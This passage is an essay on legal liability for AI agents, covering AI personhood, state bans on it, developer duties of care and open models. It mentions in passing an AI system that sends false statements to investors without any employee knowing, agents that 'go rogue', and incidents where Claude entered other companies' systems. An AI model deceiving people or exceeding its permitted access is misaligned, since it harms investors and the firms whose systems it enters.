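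Shruti Rajagopalan has a good answer for defenders of AI legal personality who ask why AI systems should be treated differently from companies, which also have limited liability. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders, such as a company's directors or a river's guardians, whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI system with its own legal personality might have no such officeholder. If the law required it to have a human director, that director would serve the purpose that personality was supposed to serve. Rajagopalan concludes that personality is neither necessary nor sufficient.

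Legal personality would also leave some gaps. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company's AI system learns that false statements attract investors and sends them without any employee knowing. The offence requires knowledge or recklessness, so a prosecutor may be unable to convict the company. Making the system a person would only move the question to what the system knew. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest treating intent as a legal tool that courts have always inferred and attributed, and attributing the conduct of AI systems to identifiable human principals. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a similar position, which rejects both legal personality and the view that AI systems are "mere tools". Attribution would be better for the investors than convicting a program with no assets, but it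 would be harsh on a company that had taken every care, because the law would treat the company as having lied when it had tried to prevent the false statements.

Some American states have already barred legal personality for AI systems. Idaho enacted a ban in 2022 that also covers animals and the environment, and Utah followed in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personality. Such laws stop a company from using an AI "person" to avoid liability, but they may not stop a similar arrangement under another name. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing American law somebody could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave. The program would then be running a company that is itself a legal person. To prevent this, a state has to regulate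 who may control a company as well as what counts as a person.

### The companies that make the models

Most practical disputes will involve systems that plainly have owners, and the difficulty will be deciding which of the businesses behind them is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The Law Commission's example of a diagnostic system helps explain why. A hospital hires a contractor, which adapts one company's general model using data prepared by another. If the system misses a tumour, the hospital owes the patient a duty of care but may have used the system exactly as intended. The model's developer may have had much more influence over the mistake, but it has never dealt with the patient, and it is unclear whether it owes her any duty.

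Open models make liability harder to assign. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the question of who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. The model's developer can't withdraw what it has released or see how people use it, so it has less control than a company that runs its own model and can update it every week. That is a reason to expect the developer to take more care before release, and to expect less of it afterward.

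Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the difficulties are exaggerated because today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind the modern law of negligence, gives this view some support. A woman found a snail in her ginger beer, and the judges held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care even though a café had sold the bottle. Courts could extend the same reasoning to a model's developer. But the snail was already in the bottle when it left the factory, whereas a model may behave badly only in combination with somebody else's instructions and tools.

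In the United States, much depends on the courts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue. Congress is drafting bills.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society depends on the developers of the most advanced models to discover the risks. Under negligence law, a developer that looks hard for dangers also produces evidence that it could have foreseen them. For example, Anthropic published re-runs of its security incidents, and a company whose systems Claude had entered could cite them in court, whereas a developer that had never run the tests would have had less to hand over. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies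 or independent experts checking that developers really investigate the risks of their models.
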